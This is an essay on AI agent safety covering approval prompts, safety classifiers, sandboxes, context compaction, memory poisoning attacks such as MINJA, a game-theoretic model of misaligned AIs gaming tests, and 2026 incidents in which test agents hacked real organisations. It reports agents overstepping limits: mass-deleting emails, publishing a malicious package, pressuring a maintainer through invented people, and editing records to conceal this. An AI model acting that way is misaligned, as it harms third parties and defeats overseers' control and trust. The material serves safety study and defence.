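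Permissions can also be wider than anyone intended. The PocketOS agent's access came from a key that somebody had left in the code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked it. An agent's real permissions therefore include those of any credentials it can find and any new access it can create.

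Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction, so the model could disregard it. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions influence what Claude tries to do, while Claude Code, the software around the model, enforces the permission rules. In auto mode, a classifier also treats a request such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But it rereads the request from the conversation each time, so the block can be lost if compaction removes the request, while a permission rule in the settings would remain in force.

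### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring a person to approve every command preserves the second assumption only if that person reads the commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that they are careless, since a careful reader would also approve 97 commands out of 100 if 97 of them were fine. Measuring their attention requires slipping in a command they should reject.

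Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

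The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. According to Anthropic's figures, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files would probably do better. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers accept fewer interruptions. But the gap is large, and Anthropic's usage data suggests that many developers don't want to read the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users have created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow any Python program.

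A rule that lets an agent run Python lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had similarly broad rules. One person had a rule that always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals. Frequent approval prompts can therefore make a system less safe by encouraging people to grant much wider permissions than the task needs.

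Even an attentive reader must judge the command shown in the prompt without seeing everything it will run. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert gives the example of `npm install`, which looks routine but can start a chain of further steps.

People seem to examine plans more closely. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections may be unrelated to safety, since a user may just want a different feature. But they suggest that people read the plans, perhaps because a plan arrives once per task and describes a decision they care about.

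### Replacing the reader with a model

Auto mode and OpenAI's optional auto-review address the shortage of human attention by having another model judge actions. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. All but 720 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of those 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so a person had to answer three requests instead of 720.

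This also makes false alarms less disruptive in long runs. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%, which is enough to affect most long runs. But after a false alarm, the agent usually only has to try again, because it receives the reason for the block and can look for an alternative.

Misses are more serious. The same classifier let through 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, though with so small a sample the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. It had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

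The two companies also limit what their reviewers see. Claude Code leaves tool results out of the requests it sends to its classifier, which protects the classifier from instructions planted in them. But if an agent deletes job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the name came from a search or the model invented it. OpenAI's reviewer doesn't see actions that stay inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't notice an agent ruining the project it was working on.

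Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison favours auto mode, but users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, not to sessions in general.

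An automatic reviewer makes accidents less likely, but it does not restore the second assumption. It replaces the human reader with another text function, whose verdict also takes effect before anyone reads it.

### Making output wait for approval

A sandbox can restore the assumption for everything outside it. Its limits apply to every program a command starts, so they also cover the hidden steps behind `npm install`. If the junction led outside the project, a sandbox that confined writes to the project should have protected the files there. But users had to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves, and in May 2026 Anthropic's documentation still described native Windows support as planned.

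Claude Code's sandbox also has gaps on other systems. Like Codex's, it covers only shell commands, and Claude Code's file-editing tools follow separate rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Codex had a similar weakness on Linux and Windows, where it allowed access to some files when it couldn't tell whether the rules permitted that access. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that version 0.150 blocks such access. Administrators therefore need to check whether a sandbox is on and what it does when it fails.

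An agent's changes inside the sandbox still take effect immediately, so a developer can protect a project by giving the agent a copy and accepting the changes later. OpenAI recommends working on a separate branch, saving versions often, and having the agent produce a patch, a file of proposed changes. A patch comes close to restoring the second assumption because it doesn't change the original until somebody applies it. People may skim a long patch as they do prompts, but they review it only once per task and can reverse it if they find a mistake.

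Undoing an action in the agent loop means returning the environment from e_(t+1) to e_t, which requires a record of e_t that the agent can't alter or delete. Codex's read-only version history provides this for saved work, but PocketOS's backups didn't, because the agent could delete them too. Version control also can't recover work that nobody has saved to it. Before running a command that might discard such work, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes and shows the result to the classifier.

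Some actions can't be undone. A company can restore a database from a backup, but it can't take back a password or an email that a stranger has read. The best protection against such actions is to withhold the permission they require. Codex's cloud version gives secrets such as passwords to the program that sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't use them by mistake, however badly it misunderstands the task.

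Limiting an agent's permissions requires somebody to predict what the task will need. If the agent lacks a permission halfway through, it must stop or ask, and frequent requests led developers to grant unlimited access. It seems sensible to let agents work freely on copies and require human approval only for the few actions that affect live systems or can't be reversed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But its testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often won't be enough. An agent asking to delete a database should at least say which database it is, whether it is live, and whether a backup exists that the agent can't delete.

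## Memory and the failure of the reset

A person who tells an agent to ask before deleting anything relies on that instruction still being in the agent's context when it reaches the delete command. Agents often work on tasks too long to fit in their context, so they can lose an instruction the user still needs. Many also keep notes from one task to the next, and those notes can include an instruction that a stranger planted weeks ago.

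Toby Ord's resets would have enforced the first assumption, that nothing carries over between runs. Resetting an agent is harder than resetting an oracle, because the agent's operators first have to find everything that has persisted from earlier runs.

### Four places where state lives

The context holds the record of the current run. When it gets too long, compaction replaces the older part with a summary. Files and databases keep text that later runs read. A developer can also train the model further, which changes its weights.

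| Where | Who writes it | Who can inspect it | What a reset has to erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The scaffold, from messages, model outputs and tool results | Whoever runs the scaffold, except for encrypted reasoning | The session record and any leftover computation on the server |
| Summary | Usually a model, prompted by the scaffold | Whoever runs the scaffold, but spotting omissions requires the original | The summary and any saved copy of the full transcript |
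| Files and databases | The agent, its user and sometimes other people | The user or operator, if they look | The entries and anything the agent later derived from them |
| Weights | The developer, through training | Nobody can read them as text | The new weights, by going back to an earlier copy |

Only the last two are meant to outlast a run, but a saved session can also carry over the first two. Compaction doesn't necessarily delete what it removes from the context, either. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a story of over six thousand messages written with Claude models in one chat. Exported data showed that after several compactions the model received a note that the full conversation was in a transcript file. After a later compaction, the model couldn't retrieve the older text and guessed wrongly at a missing event.

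The server can hold state too. To avoid repeating work, it keeps a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for tokens it has already processed. This cache should affect only speed. But *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which a scaffold abandoned a line of work and removed it from the prompt, while the server kept the cache. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover cache changed a decision that the discarded text should no longer have affected. Rebuilding the cache fixed every failure.

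In those cases the output depended on tokens that weren't in x, so even the model call was no longer a stateless function. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly on servers that keep a session's cache open from turn to turn. Ordinary caches, which reuse results only when the tokens match exactly, should be much less prone to this problem.

### Instructions lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot, in which she tells the agent to stop several times over three minutes while it keeps issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting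 it.

Yue said that the larger inbox had triggered compaction and the summary had lost her instruction. The evidence for this is her own report, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) words its entry accordingly. She wasn't sure this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

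The proposed mechanism did work in an experiment, though. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an inbox and nearly the same instruction to an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

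The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it survived (8%). When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent given a description like that may treat deletion as already agreed.

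Wang and colleagues then tested summaries on a larger set of instructions placed in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting, and summaries of shorter contexts generally kept more.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still followed their rules after compaction. In a typical test, an agent had a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, did some unrelated work, and then received a request to email an outside lawyer. Seven models never broke the rules while the rules were in the context, but broke them 30% of the time after the context had been compacted into a summary once. For five models, a separate model checked whether the summary still contained the rule. Violations were 0% when it did and 38% when it didn't.

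Chen swapped summaries between models and found that GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when it wrote its own summary but 53% of the time when DeepSeek wrote it, so the agent's compliance depended on what the summarizing model kept. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for things models learn in training to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Companies need memory most for their own policies, because the model has no other source for them.

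Chen used very short summaries, which makes the loss worse. Lengthening them from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But Wang and colleagues found low retention using prompts modelled on those in real products, so short summaries aren't the only problem.

Chen and Wang and colleagues both found that it helps to keep instructions out of the text that the summary replaces. Chen's scaffold reinserted the rule after every compaction, which used about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract instructions and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. In Chen's tests, compaction also did not affect rules in the developer's system message, which many scaffolds never summarise. Even with these measures, the model can still break a rule it can see. An email tool that can't delete anything without the user's approval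 would have protected Yue's inbox whatever the summary contained.

### How much memory adds to a fixed model

A model with a limited context can receive only a finite number of different inputs. If it always picks the most probable token, its behaviour amounts to an enormous but finite list of inputs and outputs. Computer scientists call a device with a fixed, finite number of states a finite automaton, and such a device can't do some simple things, such as check whether the brackets match in a text of unlimited length.

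External memory removes this limit. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved this for one model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, by using it to run a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer with an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol from the tape and looks up in a table what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Schuurmans chose one with only 15 states and two symbols, and replaced its table with calls to the language model.

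1. The scaffold fetches the prompt for the current state from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
2. The model returns a line of text. In state A, reading a 0, the line means "write 0, move one place right, use prompt B next".
3. Simple pattern-matching code stores these values in memory.
4. The scaffold repeats the cycle until the next prompt is "halt".

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with random sampling turned off, and the model answered each correctly. Every step of the simulation uses one of those prompts, so the combined system imitates the machine exactly for any number of steps, without any change to the model's weights.

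The proof shows that a system can exceed the limits of the model inside it, because a fixed model in a simple loop can carry out any computation with enough memory and time. The computations differ only in what the memory contains, and erasing it leaves 29 fixed replies. A tester could check all 29 and still have no general way to tell whether the system will ever stop, because Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can decide this for every program.

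Schuurmans's result is almost no evidence of practical ability, since a table with 29 rows could do the model's job. He also found the behaviour brittle: some models failed, and he couldn't get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". Running useful software this way would also take an impractically large number of calls. An ordinary agent, whose prompts vary, has no guarantee that each step is correct. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the agent has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

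*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the pattern-matching code did some of the computing in the 2023 proof. It shows that a model can simulate a universal machine without such code if its own output can grow without limit and serve as the memory. This makes the theorem stronger but no more practical. The theorem is useful for safety because it shows that a system's capabilities can change even when its weights are frozen.

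### Poisoned memories

An attacker can plant misleading records in an agent's memory without direct access to where it is stored. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack carried out entirely through ordinary questions. It targets agents that save past questions and the reasoning that answered them as examples for later use. The attacker adds a hint to a question to lead the agent to write misleading reasoning. The attacker then shortens the hint from one question to the next, until the agent has saved a normal-looking question with a wrong way of answering it. When another user asks something similar, the agent may retrieve that record and copy its reasoning.

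Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, measured the effect of such an entry once it is stored. They gave agents pairs of tools, one safe and one risky, and a prompt that favoured the safe one. Then they had the agents store an instruction, presented as a user preference, to use the risky tool. Before each test they cleared the conversation and started a new session, so only the stored memory could carry the instruction over.

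| Condition | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|
| No stored memory, or only harmless memories | 0% |
| Malicious memory, wrong tool | 97.2% to 100% |
| Malicious memory, safety steps in the wrong order | 52.8% to 69.4% |
| Malicious memory among 100 harmless ones, wrong tool | 91.7% to 100% |

The ranges cover GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect lasted for more than 30 rounds. Correcting the agent in conversation never fixed the problem permanently, because the entry was still in the store and the next task retrieved it again. Summarising interactions before saving them kept the instruction out of memory more than a third of the time, but the attack worked whenever the instruction got in.

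These rates are so high partly because the agents were using memory as intended. An assistant that remembers "always use this calendar app" should use that app. Xu and colleagues' default prompt also told the model to put stored preferences above its default guidelines, although removing that line made little difference. The agent had no good way to tell whether a stored preference came from its user or had been planted by someone else. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such memory "silently authoritative" because the agent later treats a passing remark as established knowledge.

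Memory can also go wrong more gradually. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a mix of sound and misleading memories about subjects such as health and money. The misleading ones were mostly accurate but left out a warning or generalised too far, for example by recording that coffee had cured a headache. Each model then answered three rounds of related questions, and its answers went into the memory. In one version, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice.

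With no feedback, the models gave unsafe answers about 76% of the time in the first round and 75% in the third. With biased feedback, the rate rose from 76% to 86%. The three models that were also tested without memory had much lower first-round rates in that condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave unsafe answers 27% of the time without memory and 67% with it.

Memory made hardly any difference in the same benchmark's second set of tasks, in which agents use tools such as email. Qwen3-32B's failure rate on these tasks rose from 78% in the first round to 89% in the third without memory, and from 77% to 89% with it. The later tasks must have been harder for that model, so a failure rate that rises from round to round does not by itself show that memory is making an agent worse.

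### Can stored beliefs change an agent's goals?

In these experiments, someone planted the harmful entries. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that an agent could reach a similar state through its own learning. Herd compares an agent without memory to an office worker who can't form new memories, and who can follow written instructions but is maddening to supervise. He argues that companies will therefore want agents that learn on the job. Most of what these agents learn will be harmless, such as where to file a report.

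An agent's goals affect its actions only through its beliefs. Herd imagines an agent that is trained to be helpful and harmless to people and concludes, after reflection, that some animals or AIs are people too. If it stores this conclusion, its goal applies to them as well, even though the wording hasn't changed, and the agent may act very differently. He compares this to a child who realises where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian. An agent that kept reflecting might also make its values more consistent with each other, and Herd finds it hard to predict whether the result would be better or worse.

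Herd admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. Some ChatGPT conversations, possibly with help from stored notes, had produced claims of self-awareness and a wish to survive. Models left to talk to each other at length had also made strange declarations.

The later experiments support the first half of the argument. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one stored sentence reliably changed an agent's behavior without changing its weights, so aligning the model doesn't necessarily align the agent. The second half, that agents will drift by themselves, has much less support. In Xie and colleagues' question-answering tasks, models that stored their own answers got worse only after a biased user began rewarding bad answers. This is some evidence against drift from accumulation alone, but the tests lasted only three rounds, and most of the models were already failing so often that they had little room to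 get worse.

In Chen's experiments, models that had lost a company's rule often broke it, but they mostly kept refusing what training had taught them to refuse. Training may therefore hold an agent's basic values in place while its memory changes how it applies them. That would be enough for Herd's example, in which the agent never gives up its goal of helping people. None of these experiments lets an agent reach a conclusion like the one Herd's agent reaches by itself, save it and act on it much later. Herd suggested trying this in text-based simulated worlds, where the agents wouldn't have to be very competent.

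### Agents that remember being tested

Resets can also be used in testing. An AI that wants to misbehave after its release has a reason to behave well during testing. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, use game theory to ask whether an operator can overcome this problem by erasing the AI's memory between tests.

In their model, the AI may be aligned or misaligned, and the operator can't tell which. The AI faces the same choice between a good action and a bad one in every test and again after deployment. Only the choice made after deployment has real consequences.

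- The good action gives the operator G and costs a misaligned AI 1.
- The bad action costs the operator 1 and gives a misaligned AI R.
- If the operator doesn't deploy the AI, everyone gets 0.

An aligned AI wants what the operator wants, so it always chooses the good action. A misaligned AI that knows when it is being tested chooses the good action in every test and the bad one afterwards, so the tests cannot distinguish it from an aligned AI.

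Suppose instead that the operator erases its memory after each episode and makes the tests look exactly like the real task. The AI can't tell where it is in the sequence, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability γ every time. If the operator deploys it only after it passes all N tests, a misaligned AI can expect

γ^N × [R(1 − γ) − γ]

The first factor is the probability of passing every test, and the second is the average payoff once deployed. The best choice of γ is N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R = 1 and ten tests, γ is about 45%, and the AI passes all ten about 0.04% of the time. It can't do better by behaving well more often, because it would then also behave well after deployment and gain nothing from being deployed.

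A misaligned AI that cares a lot about being deployed will behave well more often in exchange for deployment. With R = 9, it would choose the good action up to 90% of the time and still be no worse off than if it had never been deployed. If G is large enough, the operator may prefer to deploy such an AI and benefit from its mostly good behaviour rather than try to screen it out. This requires the operator to commit to a deployment policy in advance.

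If an AI has memory and knows there will be ten tests, it can tell after the tenth that the next task is real. The operator could keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this works nearly as well as testing an AI without memory, provided the operator can commit to the random schedule. Without that commitment, the tests become worthless, because an effective schedule sometimes requires the operator to deploy an AI blindly when a misaligned one would certainly misbehave.

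To see the size of the loss, take G = R = 1 and a 60% chance that the AI is misaligned. If the tests are useless, deploying the AI has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the operator does best to leave it unused and get 0. With memory erased and enough tests, the operator deploys almost only aligned AIs and gets close to 0.4, even without any commitment.

The AI in this model is a perfect strategist facing a single yes-or-no decision, and few real tasks are so easy to copy in a test. However, the copy doesn't have to be perfect, because Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works in the long run if the AI gets noisy clues about whether it is being tested. A dated file of notes on past evaluations would give the AI much stronger evidence than those clues.

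An operator can give an agent memory and still keep most of the benefit of a reset. Files are easy to copy, so the operator can run each test on a copy of the agent and its current notes, then delete the copy and everything it wrote. The original agent has no record of the test. This fails if the reset misses something, such as a message the test left in a real mailbox.

### Reading, tracing and deleting memories

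The simplest reply to these problems is that people can read and correct an agent's memory, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued, but this works only if the memory is text. In a discussion of Herd's essay, Gwern concluded that ChatGPT's memory was text in 2025, because information from another session was either available to it or not, with nothing in between. Another commenter pointed out that separate weights for every user would tie each user to particular machines, which would be expensive. If agents came to store what they learn in their weights, nobody could look through it for a bad entry.

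Misleading memories can be hard to spot even when they are stored as plain text. A line such as "always use the other payment tool" stands out, but a note that coffee cures headaches looks harmless. Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for correcting their memories, along with web search for the question-answering tasks. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers in the first round from 67% to 19%, and further in later rounds. But most models became less accurate at spotting misleading entries over successive rounds.

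Another defence is to record where each memory came from. Memory systems tend to lose this information when they merge old entries, so a stranger's claim ends up looking as reliable as the user's own instruction. Shah and Kathrotia report that this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, and that storing a source label with each entry stopped the unauthorised actions that resulted. The scaffold has to attach the label itself, because if it trusts labels found in the text, an attacker can write a false one.

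Labels also need enforcement outside the model. Xu and colleagues stored developers' rules separately from users' preferences, gave the model both, and instructed it to prioritize the rules. With the software framework LangChain, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 mini fell from 100% to 8.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed the malicious preference 63.9% of the time. With another framework, Gemini always followed it.

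In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) use ordinary code to decide whether an agent may take an action that depends on a memory. Their system signs each memory to show who wrote it and records which earlier texts it came from. Suppose an agent saves a summary of a supplier's document and retrieves it weeks later, and the summary prompts the agent to send an email. The signature is genuine because the user's own agent wrote the summary. Only the link to the supplier's document shows that an outsider may have influenced it. The agent can still use the summary to answer questions, but the system blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

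In a live test of this scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the unwanted email in 5 of 20 attempts (25%) without protection and never with it. With so few attempts, the true rate under protection could still be as high as 16%.

The links are the weak point, because software has to estimate how much one text influenced another. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the measured strength of a link starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary. By the fifth summary it is 0.22, so a system that ignores links weaker than 0.3 would miss it. Lowering the threshold catches more weak links but also marks more harmless memories as suspect. Shah and Kathrotia warn that, in the extreme case, one web page makes an entire summary untrusted.

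Deleting memories or letting them expire limits how long a bad one can do harm, and it can also improve performance. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory once the facts had changed, while agents that removed contradicted entries stayed accurate. But an expiry date doesn't prevent harm before that date, and it can remove things the user still wants. If Yue's instruction had been a stored memory with a time limit, it could have been lost when it expired, just as it apparently was in the summary.

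Deleting a memory entry is thorough only if it also removes everything made from that entry. If an agent has used a poisoned note to write three others, deleting the note leaves those three in place. Finding them requires the provenance links that Ouyang and Hou record.

For routine work, operators can avoid much of this by starting every run from the same approved memory. The agent may propose additions during a run, but they take effect only after someone has reviewed them. Between reviews, the agent's memory carries nothing new from one run to the next, although files and messages outside it still can. The agent learns more slowly, and the reviewer has to read the entries, which may be too much to expect if hundreds arrive each day. A reviewer with limited time should start with entries that came from outside text and contain instructions for the agent.

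## Network access and the failure of isolation

The fourth assumption is that the system stays where its operators put it. This depends on which computers the agent's network lets it contact, which reviewing its notes does not control. In 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute discovered that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations or people over the internet. Anthropic had believed that its tests were isolated, and had told its models so.

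### Where isolation comes from

In the notation for the agent loop, a prompt is part of the context x, so it can change only p_w(· | x), the distribution the model's output comes from. Whether a connection to another computer succeeds depends on Exec and the environment e, which here means the routers, firewalls and settings of the machines involved. Writing "you have no internet access" in a prompt changes the output distribution but not Exec or e, so the sentence is false if the machine has a working connection.

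Isolation also depends on the other machines an agent can take control of. Suppose an agent runs on machine A, which can connect only to machine B, while B can connect to the internet. The agent can reach the internet once it can run commands on B. To check isolation, an operator has to list every machine the agent might take control of, add everything those machines can reach, and repeat until the list stops growing. The agent is isolated only if nothing on the list leads outside. This is Lampson's rule that confinement must be transitive, and it matters most in hacking tests, where the agent's task is to take control of other machines.

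### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025 to find out what its models can do and what safeguards they need before release. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Outside companies build some of these exercises. The models keep their ordinary safety training during the tests. They run without the filters that normally block hacking, because those filters would hide what the models can do.

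In tests built by the company Irregular, Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In some tests the agent's own machine could reach the internet, and in others the target machines could.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents across six runs, four of which attacked the same company. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often a model with an open connection attacks a third party, because many of the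 other runs may have had no connection or never found it.

The first search, which relied on an AI agent, also missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for outside investigators, and they included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This turned up nothing else as serious. The total is four incidents in seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

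| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | It accidentally cut off its own target | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't get the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, it lost access |
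| Internal research model (one run) | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It planned to reach its target through PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems ran, then used leaked credentials to open a security company's database | The session timed out |

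The first three models looked elsewhere after failing at their tasks. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it realised its target was gone, but a fault in Anthropic's scaffold stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run from the moment its target disappeared, with a way to quit without penalty, and the model always quit within four turns. The two attacks might not have happened if the models had been able to stop.

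Mythos 5 went the furthest, spending most of its run trying to get a PyPI account and at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then argued that the site was a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

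### How Anthropic's assessment changed

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as simulated because it had told them in the prompt that there was no internet. It was also encouraged that the most recent of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real.

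A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described an operational failure, and the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. But the paper added two failures in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, supported this with experiments. In it, the company said that its claims about what Claude believed, which it had based on what Claude wrote, had been too strong.

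In one experiment, researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run separately to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results that way, about 1% of its actions. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the context, which contained a false statement about the internet and a growing record of the model's own arguments and actions. A stateless function can therefore interpret evidence correctly when given it alone but dismiss the same evidence in the middle of a long run.

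The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on the PyPI plan, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. That figure later fell to almost zero, then jumped to about 40% after the scaffold compacted the context for the second time. Compaction may have removed some of the reasoning that supported the idea that the environment was simulated, though the first compaction caused no similar jump.

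Other experiments changed the evidence and let the model continue. Adding signs that the network was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of replies mentioning this possibility from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly the same rate as without those signs. Stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the continuations. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time when it came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when three turns followed it.

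The internal research model was a less encouraging example than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it recognised the real company, the model stopped attacking within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, half the runs would still be going after about 120 more actions. If the chances aren't independent, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

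Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output gave some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts about the simulation and didn't write them down. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

In September, the company agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. By early December, METR had published no findings about the incidents. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a different subject. The fullest account therefore still comes from the company that made the models, though it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to check.

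### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

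The report also gives a figure of 19, which counts separate actions, not runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which came from nine of its 43 runs (21%) according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. With so few runs, Mythos 5's true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

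In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, whereas Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed the run because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and they shut everything down within an hour.

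AISI's sandbox worked as designed. It separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But it was never meant to separate them from the internet, so it protected only AISI. Calling an agent isolated is therefore incomplete without saying which systems it is isolated from, since an agent with no access to its operators' files can still be connected to other people's systems.

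A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google confirmed one of its models had also entered real companies' systems during testing.

### The simulation argument in reverse

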